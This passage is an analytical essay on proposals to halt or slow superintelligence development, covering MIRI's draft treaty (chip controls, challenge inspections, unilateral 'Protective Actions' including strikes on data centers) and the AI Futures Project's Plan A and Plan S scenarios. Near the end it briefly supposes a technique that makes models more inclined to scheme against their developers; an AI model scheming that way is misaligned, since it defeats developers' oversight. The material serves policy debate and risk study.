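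Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a more practical case for regulating chips in July 2026 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He was defending Plan A, the policy in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, but its chip rules overlap with MIRI's. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this to how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep their stock secure and record sales. He says doctors find the paperwork maddening, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and nobody thinks the rules have made the country a dictatorship. He guesses that chip companies would go from about average in how heavily they are regulated to the top 5 percent of industries. He adds that the Trump administration quietly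 imposed several such rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers, and that he had heard no complaints about tyranny.

Alexander also argues that ordinary people could keep their devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, and according to Plan A, training one frontier model on phones and computers would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. Nobody could arrange that in secret. As with the sixteen H100s, though, this depends on how efficient the algorithms are. After three years of improvement at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the same model would require only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the world's devices. That is still a huge number of devices, but it reflects the same trend that worried the critic.

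His defense is persuasive for registering and inspecting chips, because only a few companies make them, few individuals own enough to notice the rules, and inspectors would be examining machines rather than people. It does not extend to MIRI's research restrictions, which would allow officials to question scientists about their work, place auditors in their offices and prosecute some of them for experiments small enough to run on two servers. Plan A takes the opposite approach to research and would require AI companies to publish their algorithms, so that firms in several countries could build equally good models and none could dominate the others. MIRI would forbid most of that work and treat publishing it as a separate violation.

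## MIRI's draft treaties: states that refuse to join or break the rules

Chip registries, inspectors and lists of approved methods work only in countries whose governments accept them. For governments that don't, MIRI's draft treaties rely first on persuasion and, as a last resort, on force.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understand that a superintelligence would kill its makers too will keep a treaty and help enforce it, because they want to live. An unconvinced leader would face an alliance of leaders who did understand. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all stating plainly that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They doubt that even a skeptic would want to test such a coalition. If one did, members might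 have to use military force, and they accept that this could mean war if the other country escalated.

### Whether leaders will share the belief

If a superintelligence really would kill its makers, the rest of the argument is fairly strong. Scher similarly said in his 2025 talk that AI has a self-destructive aspect that other dangerous technologies may lack. Yudkowsky and Soares offer North Korea as evidence that even reckless governments avoid suicide. It defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war.

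The example works only for a leader who already agrees that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and so sees building one as like launching the missiles. A leader who thinks it is controllable would compare building one to acquiring the missiles, which is what North Korea did.

So much depends on whether leaders come to believe that superintelligence is deadly. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A leader who wanted to know more would presumably ask scientists, most of whom would not predict near-certain doom. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at top AI conferences what would happen if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Only 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Even after consulting widely and honestly,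 the leaders of a reckless state might decide to take the risk.

Fear does not always lead to restraint. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. All three kept building AI, and their defense is that no company can end the race by dropping out. A treaty would remove that excuse, but a leader would then have to believe both that superintelligence is deadly and that everyone else will stop. Only good inspections can establish that the others are stopping.

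By November 2025, MIRI was planning for a world where the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone is only partly shared. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible case in which either the United States or China is fairly confident of this, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some other states and technology companies are openly hostile to a halt, and a few of them want the wealth and power regardless of the risk. A treaty for that world needs rules for people who have heard the argument for a halt and rejected it.

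### What members owe and what outsiders lose

Article I of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows only members to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Each member must also "assist, or not impede" other members' reasonable measures to stop such activity in countries outside the treaty.

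The drafters contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the nuclear powers promise only not to help others get the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite eighty years without a large nuclear war as a sign that this kind of enforcement works. The drafters more cautiously note that the NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, but that a single superintelligence outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

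Members do not have to take part in enforcement, as MIRI confirms in its 2026 summary of the November agreement. They only have to avoid impeding other members' enforcement, but even that could be demanding. A member that closed its airspace to another member's bombers to stay neutral would arguably be impeding them.

Under Article XI, a government that suspects another member of cheating notifies it and the executive council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, traces the procedure to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and warns that even five may be too slow for AI. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the council can collect more evidence or approve a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring,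 make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "Protective Actions."

The drafters hope these deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. They add that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Article XI covers only complaints by one member about another, so a holdout has no right to a hearing and no procedure for clearing itself of a false accusation. Its surest way to get inspectors who could vouch for it would be to join.

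### Who may use force, and on what evidence

Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty allows any single member to take Protective Actions against any state or other actor, whether or not the target has joined the treaty. These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The member does not need the council's permission.

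It does need "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at building or deploying a superintelligence. The draft does not define "credible," but Article II makes the aim easy to establish by automatically counting any unauthorized AI development that exceeds the legal limits on training as an attempt to build superintelligence. This is sensible in one way, since spies can estimate the size of a data center much more easily than its owner's intentions. But the bar is low enough that a holdout would meet it just by repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model anyone can already download.

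The response must also be necessary and proportionate, and bombing a country for copying DeepSeek-V3 would be neither. Article XII contains several other limits:

- Force is a last resort. Members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations."
- The attacker must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements."
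- It may not use the attack as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or extracting resources.
- It must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once someone verifies that the chips are surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has abated.

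The exception for time-sensitive situations could make the first rule ineffective. Any training run gets closer to completion every day, so an attacker could nearly always claim that it had no time for sanctions. The drafters set no minimum period for trying them.

The article also leaves a gap on inspections. It lists the breaches that can justify force, including illegal training, undeclared chips and banned research. Refusing a challenge inspection breaches Article X, which is not on the list. The council could recommend Protective Actions against a member that turned inspectors away, but on a strict reading another member could not attack for that reason alone. In practice, most governments would treat a refusal as evidence of a more serious breach.

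In the most unusual provision, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression and not to retaliate. This binds the target only if it has joined, so a government that signed would be agreeing in advance that other states might lawfully bomb its data centers. The executive council reviews each action and can impose the same penalties as for any other violation if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

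### The legal basis and the precedents

Article XII cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defense against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs." Some governments interpret it as also covering an attack that is about to happen, but a data center that might produce a dangerous AI in several months is a much less immediate threat than an army massing at the border. Members could agree among themselves not to object to such strikes, but they could not waive the rights of a country outside the treaty, and the Charter takes priority over any other treaty that conflicts with it.

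If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists precedents in its commentary. The first is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council may order military action to keep the peace. The others are UN sanctions against Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years.

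These examples show that powerful states sometimes use sabotage and bombing to keep weapons from others. But no treaty authorized Stuxnet or the 2025 strikes. The Charter is the only precedent in which states agreed in advance that others might use force against them, and it leaves that decision to the Security Council, whereas Article XII gives it to any member that finds its own evidence convincing. Scher and colleagues say that the precedents they cite show a measure is feasible but do not guarantee that it will work.

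Most arms control treaties leave all of this unsaid. The drafters explain that they were explicit because the threat of force is central to making the treaty work, and a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Writing the rule down also let them attach limits to it. That is a reasonable defense, since a government determined to bomb a data center would do so even without Article XII, and would then not have to tell anyone its reasons.

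### "Disrupt, slow, or impede"

The main text of the November report is much less blunt. Scher and colleagues write that members would respond to a rogue project with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Depending on how things developed, countries could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. They do not mention missiles in this passage, and say only that countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms control agreements.

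The appendix repeats Article XII almost word for word, including military action to destroy AI hardware, so the vaguer wording changes how the proposal sounds more than what it permits. A reader who skipped the appendix might conclude that MIRI had softened its position. A diplomat could quote the vaguer wording without having to defend airstrikes, which is probably useful, but it loses some of the clarity that the drafters say deterrence needs.

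Some of the smaller changes in the appendix matter more, including a change in wording. The first draft repeatedly states what each member "shall" do, while the November agreement mostly uses the present tense, so that a member "does not" develop superintelligence. Lawyers usually read "shall" as a sign of a binding duty, and governments often avoid it in agreements they do not intend to be legally binding. If the November agreement was not meant to be binding, its promise not to retaliate after a strike would carry less weight.

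The council's new rules have a larger effect. The United States and China must now agree on every decision, so China can block both an inspection and a finding that it broke the rules. It cannot block an American strike, because Article XII still lets any member act alone. Afterward, the United States could veto a finding that its strike was unjustified. China's promise not to retaliate covers only strikes that meet the article's requirements, and the two governments would have no way to settle whether this one did. A serious dispute is therefore more likely to end in force, because either country can veto peaceful measures but not a strike by the other.

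### Stopping holdouts without universal membership

Many people object that a halt is pointless if even a few countries stay out. In a later post answering this objection, MIRI first concedes that holdouts cause trouble even if they never come close to superintelligence. Members have to pay to monitor them, which burdens small countries and early joiners most. A member could secretly move forbidden research to a holdout's territory, and top researchers might emigrate there. Companies in member states would face competitors with no safety rules, and would lobby their governments to stay out as well.

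The worst case is a holdout that rushes to build superintelligence. MIRI expects that if members were not sure they could stop it, some might abandon the agreement and join the race. A single holdout could then destroy the coalition even if it never built superintelligence.

MIRI would deal with holdouts mainly by limiting their access to AI chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, anyone else would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. Holdouts could not buy new ones, their old ones would wear out, and monitoring inside the coalition would keep them from renting its chips over the internet. Members would ban imports of AI services from holdouts and could arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get technical and financial help.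 The coalition would fund safer research posts for former AI developers, making those developers more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

This seems right for a country that has few chips when the halt begins. For one that already has many, it depends on whether chips wear out faster than algorithms improve. Suppose half of a holdout's chips fail over four years. If its algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for the world as a whole, its effective computing capacity would still grow 40-fold over that period. An isolated country would surely progress more slowly, but even at 1.5-fold a year, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. It therefore considers it vital that every country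 with very large numbers of chips join.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek forbidden technology. North Korea faced crippling sanctions after it left the NPT but still has nuclear weapons, so its case shows how governments respond to a holdout better than it shows how to stop one.

The argument also assumes that the United States and China are both members. On the forum LessWrong, eva b presented a plan for middle powers to form their own coalition and deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would have some leverage, since ASML, for example, is based in the Netherlands. One reader objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time until leaving looked attractive. Heavy penalties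 for leaving might help, but only if members feared them more than US pressure.

### A wartime alliance

*The Coalition* argues that the agreement resembles a military alliance between rivals facing a common enemy more than it resembles the NPT. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. If American and Chinese leaders saw superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis, MIRI suggests, they would set aside their quarrels just as easily. They might also accept the expense, since a halt should cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual GDP.

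The comparison with past coalitions explains better than the NPT does why superpowers might restrain themselves, since the NPT let five countries keep their bombs. But it gives less reason to expect that restraint to last. The Chinese coalition, the longest-lived of MIRI's seven examples, lasted about ten years, and several lasted only two or three. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and that a halt might have to continue for decades.

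In each of the historical cases, the enemy was also visible, and usually already attacking. MIRI admits that superintelligence is not an external enemy in that sense and that the danger is not yet clear, but it expects this to change. A successful halt, however, would keep the danger from becoming visible, so after fifteen quiet years a new president could reasonably ask whether it had ever been real.

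*The Coalition* also conflicts with the commentary on Article XII, which puts deterrence at the core of the agreement and says the option of force is there to restrain even leaders who think superintelligence would benefit them. *The Coalition* argues that deterrence will fail because enough powerful actors believe they can win the race, so the coalition must "defeat" them by making unsafe superintelligence impossible to build. In a country with few chips, export controls and chip monitoring might achieve this without violence. If a well-equipped country could not be deterred, members would have to expect to use force under Article XII instead of hoping the threat would be enough.

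### Whether a treaty can carry the burden

One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book compared its plea for a treaty to warning that a drug cartel war is about to break out on your street, then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution against violence. The critic argued that if the danger is as great as they think, an adequate response would take something on the scale of a world government, or a worldwide manhunt for everyone who knows how to build advanced AI and refuses to give it up. Governments would also have to accept the risk of nuclear war with China. The critic did not expect these measures to work either, and had no better plan.

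The book's defenders replied that it asks only for a few major powers to agree to destroy any data center they are not allowed to monitor. They considered this unlikely but vastly easier than founding a world government. One of them added that such an agreement would substantially reduce the problem, but that "enough" would be too strong a word.

The comparison to a homeowners' association is not quite fair, because an association has no weapons and no control over the cartels. The United States and China have weapons and the leading AI companies. A treaty between them would be closer to a truce between the cartels, which could hold as long as both sides thought fighting would be worse.

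The critic is right, though, that signing a treaty does not create the will to enforce it. In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, with punishments for cheating that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused, and within a few years it had its own bomb. Article XII faces the same difficulty because it asks governments to give up their protection from punishment before they know who would impose it.

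MIRI replies that political will often seems to be missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. Its summary describes how the two governments might work up to an agreement, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and with tracking chips at home. Next they would set up direct lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. This order is sensible, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But none of the steps involves using force together, which is the hardest part, so the two governments would reach Article XII without having practiced it.

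### A holdout with 100,000 chips

A rich country without nuclear weapons might buy 100,000 H100s before the halt and then decline to join the online treaty. At half of peak speed, those chips could exceed the legal training limit in six hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about 117 days. The treaty gives other governments fewer ways to deal with this country than with a member.

| Stage | If the country is a member | If it is a holdout |
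|---|---|---|
| Questions | Must explain itself within 5 days | Need not answer |
| Inspection | Must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council approves | Need not admit anyone |
| Ruling | Council decides whether it broke the treaty | No procedure |
| Force | Any member may act on credible evidence | Any member may act on credible evidence |
| Retaliation | Has promised not to retaliate | Has made no promise |

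Suppose an American satellite detects unusual heat from a warehouse in a country that has not joined the treaty. Under Article X, members may look for dangerous work in such countries but are not required to. An engineer from the site then flees to a member state with documents suggesting that a large training run began two weeks earlier. The treaty entitles the engineer and their family to asylum.

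When the executive council asks for an explanation, the holdout replies that the warehouse runs chatbots for its citizens, which a member could lawfully do under supervision. The engineer may be mistaken or lying, but nobody can send inspectors to find out.

Members impose sanctions and freeze the holdout's assets. They have already cut off its chip supply, so these measures mainly hurt the rest of its economy, and they must do so within the remaining 103 days. Members also appeal to the Security Council, but a permanent member with a naval base in the holdout's territory vetoes any action. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, called the veto "critically dysfunctional" because a single country can block essential enforcement. Article XII requires only an appeal to the Council, so members may act even after a veto.

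With 60 days left, someone has to decide whether to attack. Every member benefits if the project stops, but whoever stops it bears most of the cost and the risk of retaliation. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If *r* is the cost of acting as a fraction of the cost of letting the project finish, and *n* states could act but do not coordinate, then the chance that nobody acts is

*r*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

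If *r* is one tenth, the chance that no state acts is 1 percent with two states and about 6 percent with the six that Yudkowsky and Soares name. Real governments would talk to each other, which should lower the risk, but the treaty does not make anyone responsible for acting.

Article XII does not rank the kinds of Protective Action, but MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware. Suppose the United States volunteers to act against the holdout. American hackers corrupt the training run, but the holdout restores it from a backup two weeks later. The United States then bombs the warehouse with aircraft based in a neighboring member state and announces that it will stop when the holdout surrenders its remaining chips.

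The holdout fires missiles at the neighbor's air base. The neighbor had only agreed not to impede the strike, and the treaty does not oblige any other member to defend it. *The Coalition* distinguishes its kind of alliance from mutual-defense pacts like NATO, but a country hosting the bombers would want mutual defense. If it expected to face the missiles alone, it might refuse to lend the base.

Ending the operation is also difficult. The treaty's agency cannot certify that the work has stopped unless the holdout lets its inspectors in, and the government may be even less willing to do so after an airstrike on one of its buildings. The United States could declare that the threat had abated, but it could be wrong, because some of the chips might have been moved out of the warehouse before the strike.

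The executive council then reviews what happened. Eight of its fifteen members could find the strike unjustified and call for sanctions against the United States. Under the November agreement, that finding would also need the United States' own vote. Article XII does not require an attacker to show anyone its evidence beforehand, so if the warehouse had only been running chatbots, other governments might not examine the engineer's documents until this review.

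## AI 2040: a shutdown expected to break down and a slowdown backed by destroying chips

MIRI wrote rules for a halt but did not describe how they would work five or ten years later. The AI Futures Project came closer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario released on July 9, 2026, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that day that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

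AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, a slowdown. A full halt appears as Plan S, one of four alternatives. The group says Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A, but expects the deal behind it to fail eventually.

AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not its best guess about the future, but it regards the plan's effects after governments adopt it as predictions. It assumes that the two governments sign and predicts that they mostly comply, so critics can fairly test its view of enforcement as a forecast.

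### Plan S

The five plans cover the main choices open to the US government. Under Plan D, American companies race to superintelligence. Under Plan C, they use up their lead to work on safety, and under Plan B, the United States sabotages its Chinese rivals. Plan S is a halt to all progress in frontier AI, meant to last at least a few years, as Larsen (2026) defines it in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work that he published the day after the scenario. Versions of Plan S set different conditions for resuming work, such as progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors or more intelligent humans.

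A podcast episode, *AI 2040 Plan S Shut It All Down*, retells the plan in more detail. It appears to be machine-made, so its details may be unreliable. In its account, the United States and China station auditors inside each other's AI projects, track every advanced chip, and log what each data center does so that nobody can start a large training run. Existing models keep running. The two governments also ban research on algorithms, which becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress slows at least tenfold.

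These measures closely resemble MIRI's. The main difference is how long each group expects them to last. AI Futures Project writes that the main downside of Plan S is that "the shutdown deal will probably break ..." and the podcast describes a collapse within a decade as plausible. In the scenario, the pause begins when superintelligence is about a year away. A tenfold slowdown would turn that year into ten, so superintelligence could arrive at about the same time as the deal collapses.

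One of the scenario's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that an international pause or slowdown declines within five years. In about half of those cases the deal collapses, and in the other half it still exists but no longer works well. If the risk stayed constant, a deal would have roughly a 40 percent chance of still working well after ten years, and about a 6 percent chance after the thirty that Yudkowsky thought the world might need. He suspects that Plan S would be less stable than Plan A, because better AI could help governments develop the technology to check on each other. But he isn't confident, since better AI could also upset the balance between them.

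The consequences of a collapse would depend on what had happened to chips during the halt. Plan S freezes models, but one reader noticed that it apparently lets chip factories expand and chip designs improve. After several decades, a new race would start with far more hardware than the one the halt interrupted, and the halt might have done more harm than good. An early collapse would be less dangerous but would also waste much of the effort. If the deal failed after three years, governments would have gained three years to prepare, but without the alignment research that the stronger AI allowed under Plan A could have done.

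Another reader asked why governments willing to make such a deal would not also dismantle the chip industry. They could scrap many of the existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that print the circuits, and disperse the engineers. If the deal then broke down, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another.

AI Futures Project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. It worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. While everyone else made no progress, the project might make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research. Under Plan A, the same project would gain little because lawful companies would be far ahead of it.

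The reader doubted that either government would attempt a secret project, because both would have wrecked their own chip industries out of fear, spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding the site, and other states would then bomb it. The reader also believed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years. If that is right, a project that went into hiding in 2030 would have few working chips by 2040 unless its owner had stored plenty of spares, and the group's example overstates the danger. A third participant put less weight on shared fear. In simple two-player models, fear determines how low the two governments set the limit, but each can still gain an advantage by secretly going a little beyond it.

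Larsen wrote that nobody had publicly played out a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. He is right about the proposals he linked to, which include Yudkowsky's TIME essay and *Superintelligence Strategy*. But his own group, AI Futures Project, also described its halt scenario, Plan S, in less detail and left the outcome open. Larsen would like somebody to write the full version.

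### The 2029 deal

Plan A begins with its own short halt. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. In *Executive summary*, one reader's outline of the scenario, they declare their computing infrastructure, stop all new training runs, negotiate at length and then resume under joint rules. Training restarts in January 2030. AI that matches the best human experts in every field arrives around 2035, and companies hold it at that level for about five years while researchers work on alignment. Even at this slower pace, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director.

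In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander writes that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which Alexander considers easy because so few companies can design them. They then track down the existing chips, and he thinks they could trace 98.5 percent of them. Finally, every chip, new or old, goes to a secure data center that both sides can audit. Inspectors tap the data centers' networks, and the plan's target for this stage is 99.99 percent confidence that they have verified 99.9 percent of the computing power.

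Companies must also publish their algorithms, a policy the group calls total research transparency. This lets outsiders see how companies train their AI, and regulators ban the methods they consider too dangerous. The finished models stay secret. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that a thief could strip the safeguards out of a finished model with far less computing power than it takes to train a new one from published code.

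A company that must publish any better algorithm it develops has less reason to pay for the research. The group counts this as an advantage because it wants progress to come from adding chips rather than from new ideas. A government can reverse progress that depends on chips by blowing up data centers, but it can't undo the discovery of an algorithm.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Chips multiply during the slowdown because Plan A favors them over ideas. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while rules alone keep companies from using it to speed up AI research. If the rules failed, the resulting race would be much faster than the one Plan A had prevented.

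Larsen's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power for research, the final sprint to superintelligence would be six times slower. If the relationship also holds in the other direction, a hundred times more computing power would make the sprint 36 times faster, and a year of progress would take about ten days. Davidson argues that this speedup hardly matters to someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99 percent likely to end in extinction. But for someone who puts that risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of chips to keep the race slow, Plan A could make the outcome much worse if it broke down.

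AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada, next to the United States, so that each country can easily destroy the other's. Each also holds kill switches for the other's chips. If the deal fails, either side can destroy the other's new chips, knowing that it will lose its own in return, and both end up with roughly the hardware they had before the deal.

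The idea is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a year earlier. Hendrycks complained that the group had not cited it, even though he had pointed out the similarity before publication. AI Futures Project apologized for the oversight and promised a footnote. The newer version improves on the older one in some ways. Both governments would arrange in advance for the targets to be easy to find and hit, so attackers would not have to guess which building housed a dangerous project or hope that hackers could disable it.

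One reader objected that Mongolia's power grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts, while a single leading training run already uses about 1. The group replied that data centers on this scale would need new power plants wherever they were located. The reply seems fair, since the choice of country matters much less than whether the threat would work.

Destroying chips would not remove the algorithms developed during the slowdown. Davidson notes that published but forbidden algorithms pile up alongside the chips, and that a government that left the deal could start using all of them almost at once. Bombing the data centers would return hardware to its 2029 level but leave the algorithms of 2035. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, six years of progress would make each surviving chip about 700 times as useful as before. Plan A is meant to slow that progress considerably,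 but even 1.5-fold improvement a year would make each chip 11 times as useful over that period.

A cheating government might also act before the bombs fell. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry suggested that a government that had secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan how to move a few percent of the new chips out of range, then run the AI on those. With so many chips and robots in the world, it could also turn them into an army fairly quickly. If they didn't exist, a covert project would first have to build factories that satellites could see.

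Scale is also a problem, because AI would be doing most of the work in both economies by the mid-2030s, and destroying the chips would be like shutting down most of a country's industry. A president might do that to stop a rival from seizing the world, but would hardly do it because a Chinese company had trained one model with a forbidden technique, and Chinese leaders would know that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes AI Futures Project for writing only half of a deal. The scenario describes in detail the standoff and how computing power is made visible, but says almost nothing about how the two governments decide together which uses to permit, or what they do about a forbidden use short of destroying chips. MIRI's drafts have the opposite weakness, since they lay out complaints, deadlines and rulings but leave it unclear whether anyone would carry out the strike.

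### Whether a covert project could win

The other way to cheat is to hide chips before the inspectors arrive. AI Futures Project's model of this is more detailed than any in the other plans discussed so far. In the branch of the scenario about a Chinese covert project, the government hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the covert project in the model has about one-thirtieth of the computing power that each leading company had before the deal.

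One reader calculated that the covert project would match the best human experts in 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. The reader asked why it would need more than ten years, since the leading companies had been about a year away in 2030 and the project could read nearly all the published research. AI Futures Project answered that computing power drives most of the progress, and the project has very little. The group also tries to limit how much the project can learn from others, which is another reason the group prefers chips to algorithms.

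Larsen's estimate allows a rough check. If every tenfold cut in computing power slows research by the same factor of six, then a project with *r* times less computing power will take

6^(log₁₀ *r*)

times as long. With *r* equal to 30, this comes to 14. A year's work that began in 2030 would finish in 2044, the same date the reader found. But Larsen gives the factor of six an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8, which would put the project's finish anywhere from 2036 to 2052. He attributes most of this uncertainty to disagreement about how fast software is improving.

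The number of hidden chips matters just as much. The interview with Kokotajlo uses an estimate that governments could account for about 99 percent of the world's computing power. The 1 percent unaccounted for would be 2 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and Alexander's figure of 98.5 percent would leave 3 million.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Disadvantage against a leading company | Time for one year's work |
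|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 30 times | 14 years |
| 2 million | 7.5 times | 5 years |
| 3 million | 5 times | 3.5 years |

No government would control all the missing chips, because many would belong to small companies and universities. But the comparison shows how much the forecast depends on the first few months, when the two countries draw up their declarations. A government that hid four times as many chips as the group assumes might have superintelligence by 2035, when the lawful companies would just be matching human experts.

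AI Futures Project concludes that cheating would not be worth it because a covert project has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. But deterring cheating also requires a high chance of getting caught, since a project that failed only because it was slow could go undetected, and the government would then lose only the chips and the cost of running them. The group thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of this size even without new technology, but it is less sure of that than of detection with the better tools it expects by 2040.

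A commenter on the scenario raised a different worry, that China could gain by joining Plan A and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit whether or not it cheated, so the comment is more a reason to doubt that China would sign sincerely than to expect it to build a hidden data center.

By 2040 the group is very confident that no covert project exists, partly because governments can by then use AI lie detectors on each other's officials. A leader who refused the test would need a good excuse. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, points out that such tools will be weak when the deal has to start. This is a problem because, in the group's model, the best opportunity to hide chips comes at the beginning. The group estimates about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will exist under Plan A, and says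 the plan does not depend on them.

Growth in computing power would make the inspectors' job harder in the meantime. If they had verified 99.9 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would remain unverified, less than half of what the modeled covert project uses. After a hundredfold increase, the same percentage would leave 20 million unverified. Inspectors would have to verify a larger share just to keep the unverified total from growing, although a cheater would also face lawful competitors with a hundred times more computing power than before.

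### An algorithm that needs few chips

These calculations would be useless if someone discovered how to build superintelligence with a small number of chips. One reader thought this would probably happen, and that Plan A would then require the discoverer to publish the method. The reader wanted such research kept secret instead, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learn. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories to make sure neither side was racing.

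*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden leaps that work with far less computing power than the leading projects use have been rare, and that there is no reason to think Plan A would put more effort into finding one. Another reader estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which agrees with the evidence that the two biggest recent innovations helped mainly at scale. The past rate of such leaps is reassuring for a few years but less so for the decade of Plan A, when millions of AI systems as good as the best human scientists would be available to help search for one.

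Secrecy would not solve the problem either. Another participant pointed out that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm as soon as anyone found it. Each could then run it in secret on chips the other could not find. The deal would survive only if both were frightened enough not to use the algorithm, even knowing that the other might. AI Futures Project said it was open to stricter rules if governments had the will for them, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge companies' safety claims.

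Requiring every company to publish its research may also discourage research less than the group had hoped. Scientists like to publish, so the rule could help companies recruit them. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted a version of this argument on a podcast and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

The reader who preferred to destroy chip factories imagined those regulators at work. This in effect applied scenario scrutiny to a plan from the people who invented that method. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics write to the American regulator that the model seems smarter, though the standard tests do not show it. The American agency has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a floating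 data center that harms fish. By the time it reaches the Indian regulator, European companies and two American ones have copied the technique. A month later, new measurements suggest that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme against their developers. The president must now persuade other leaders to make their companies give up a technique they already depend on, and threaten war over a score that few of those leaders understand.

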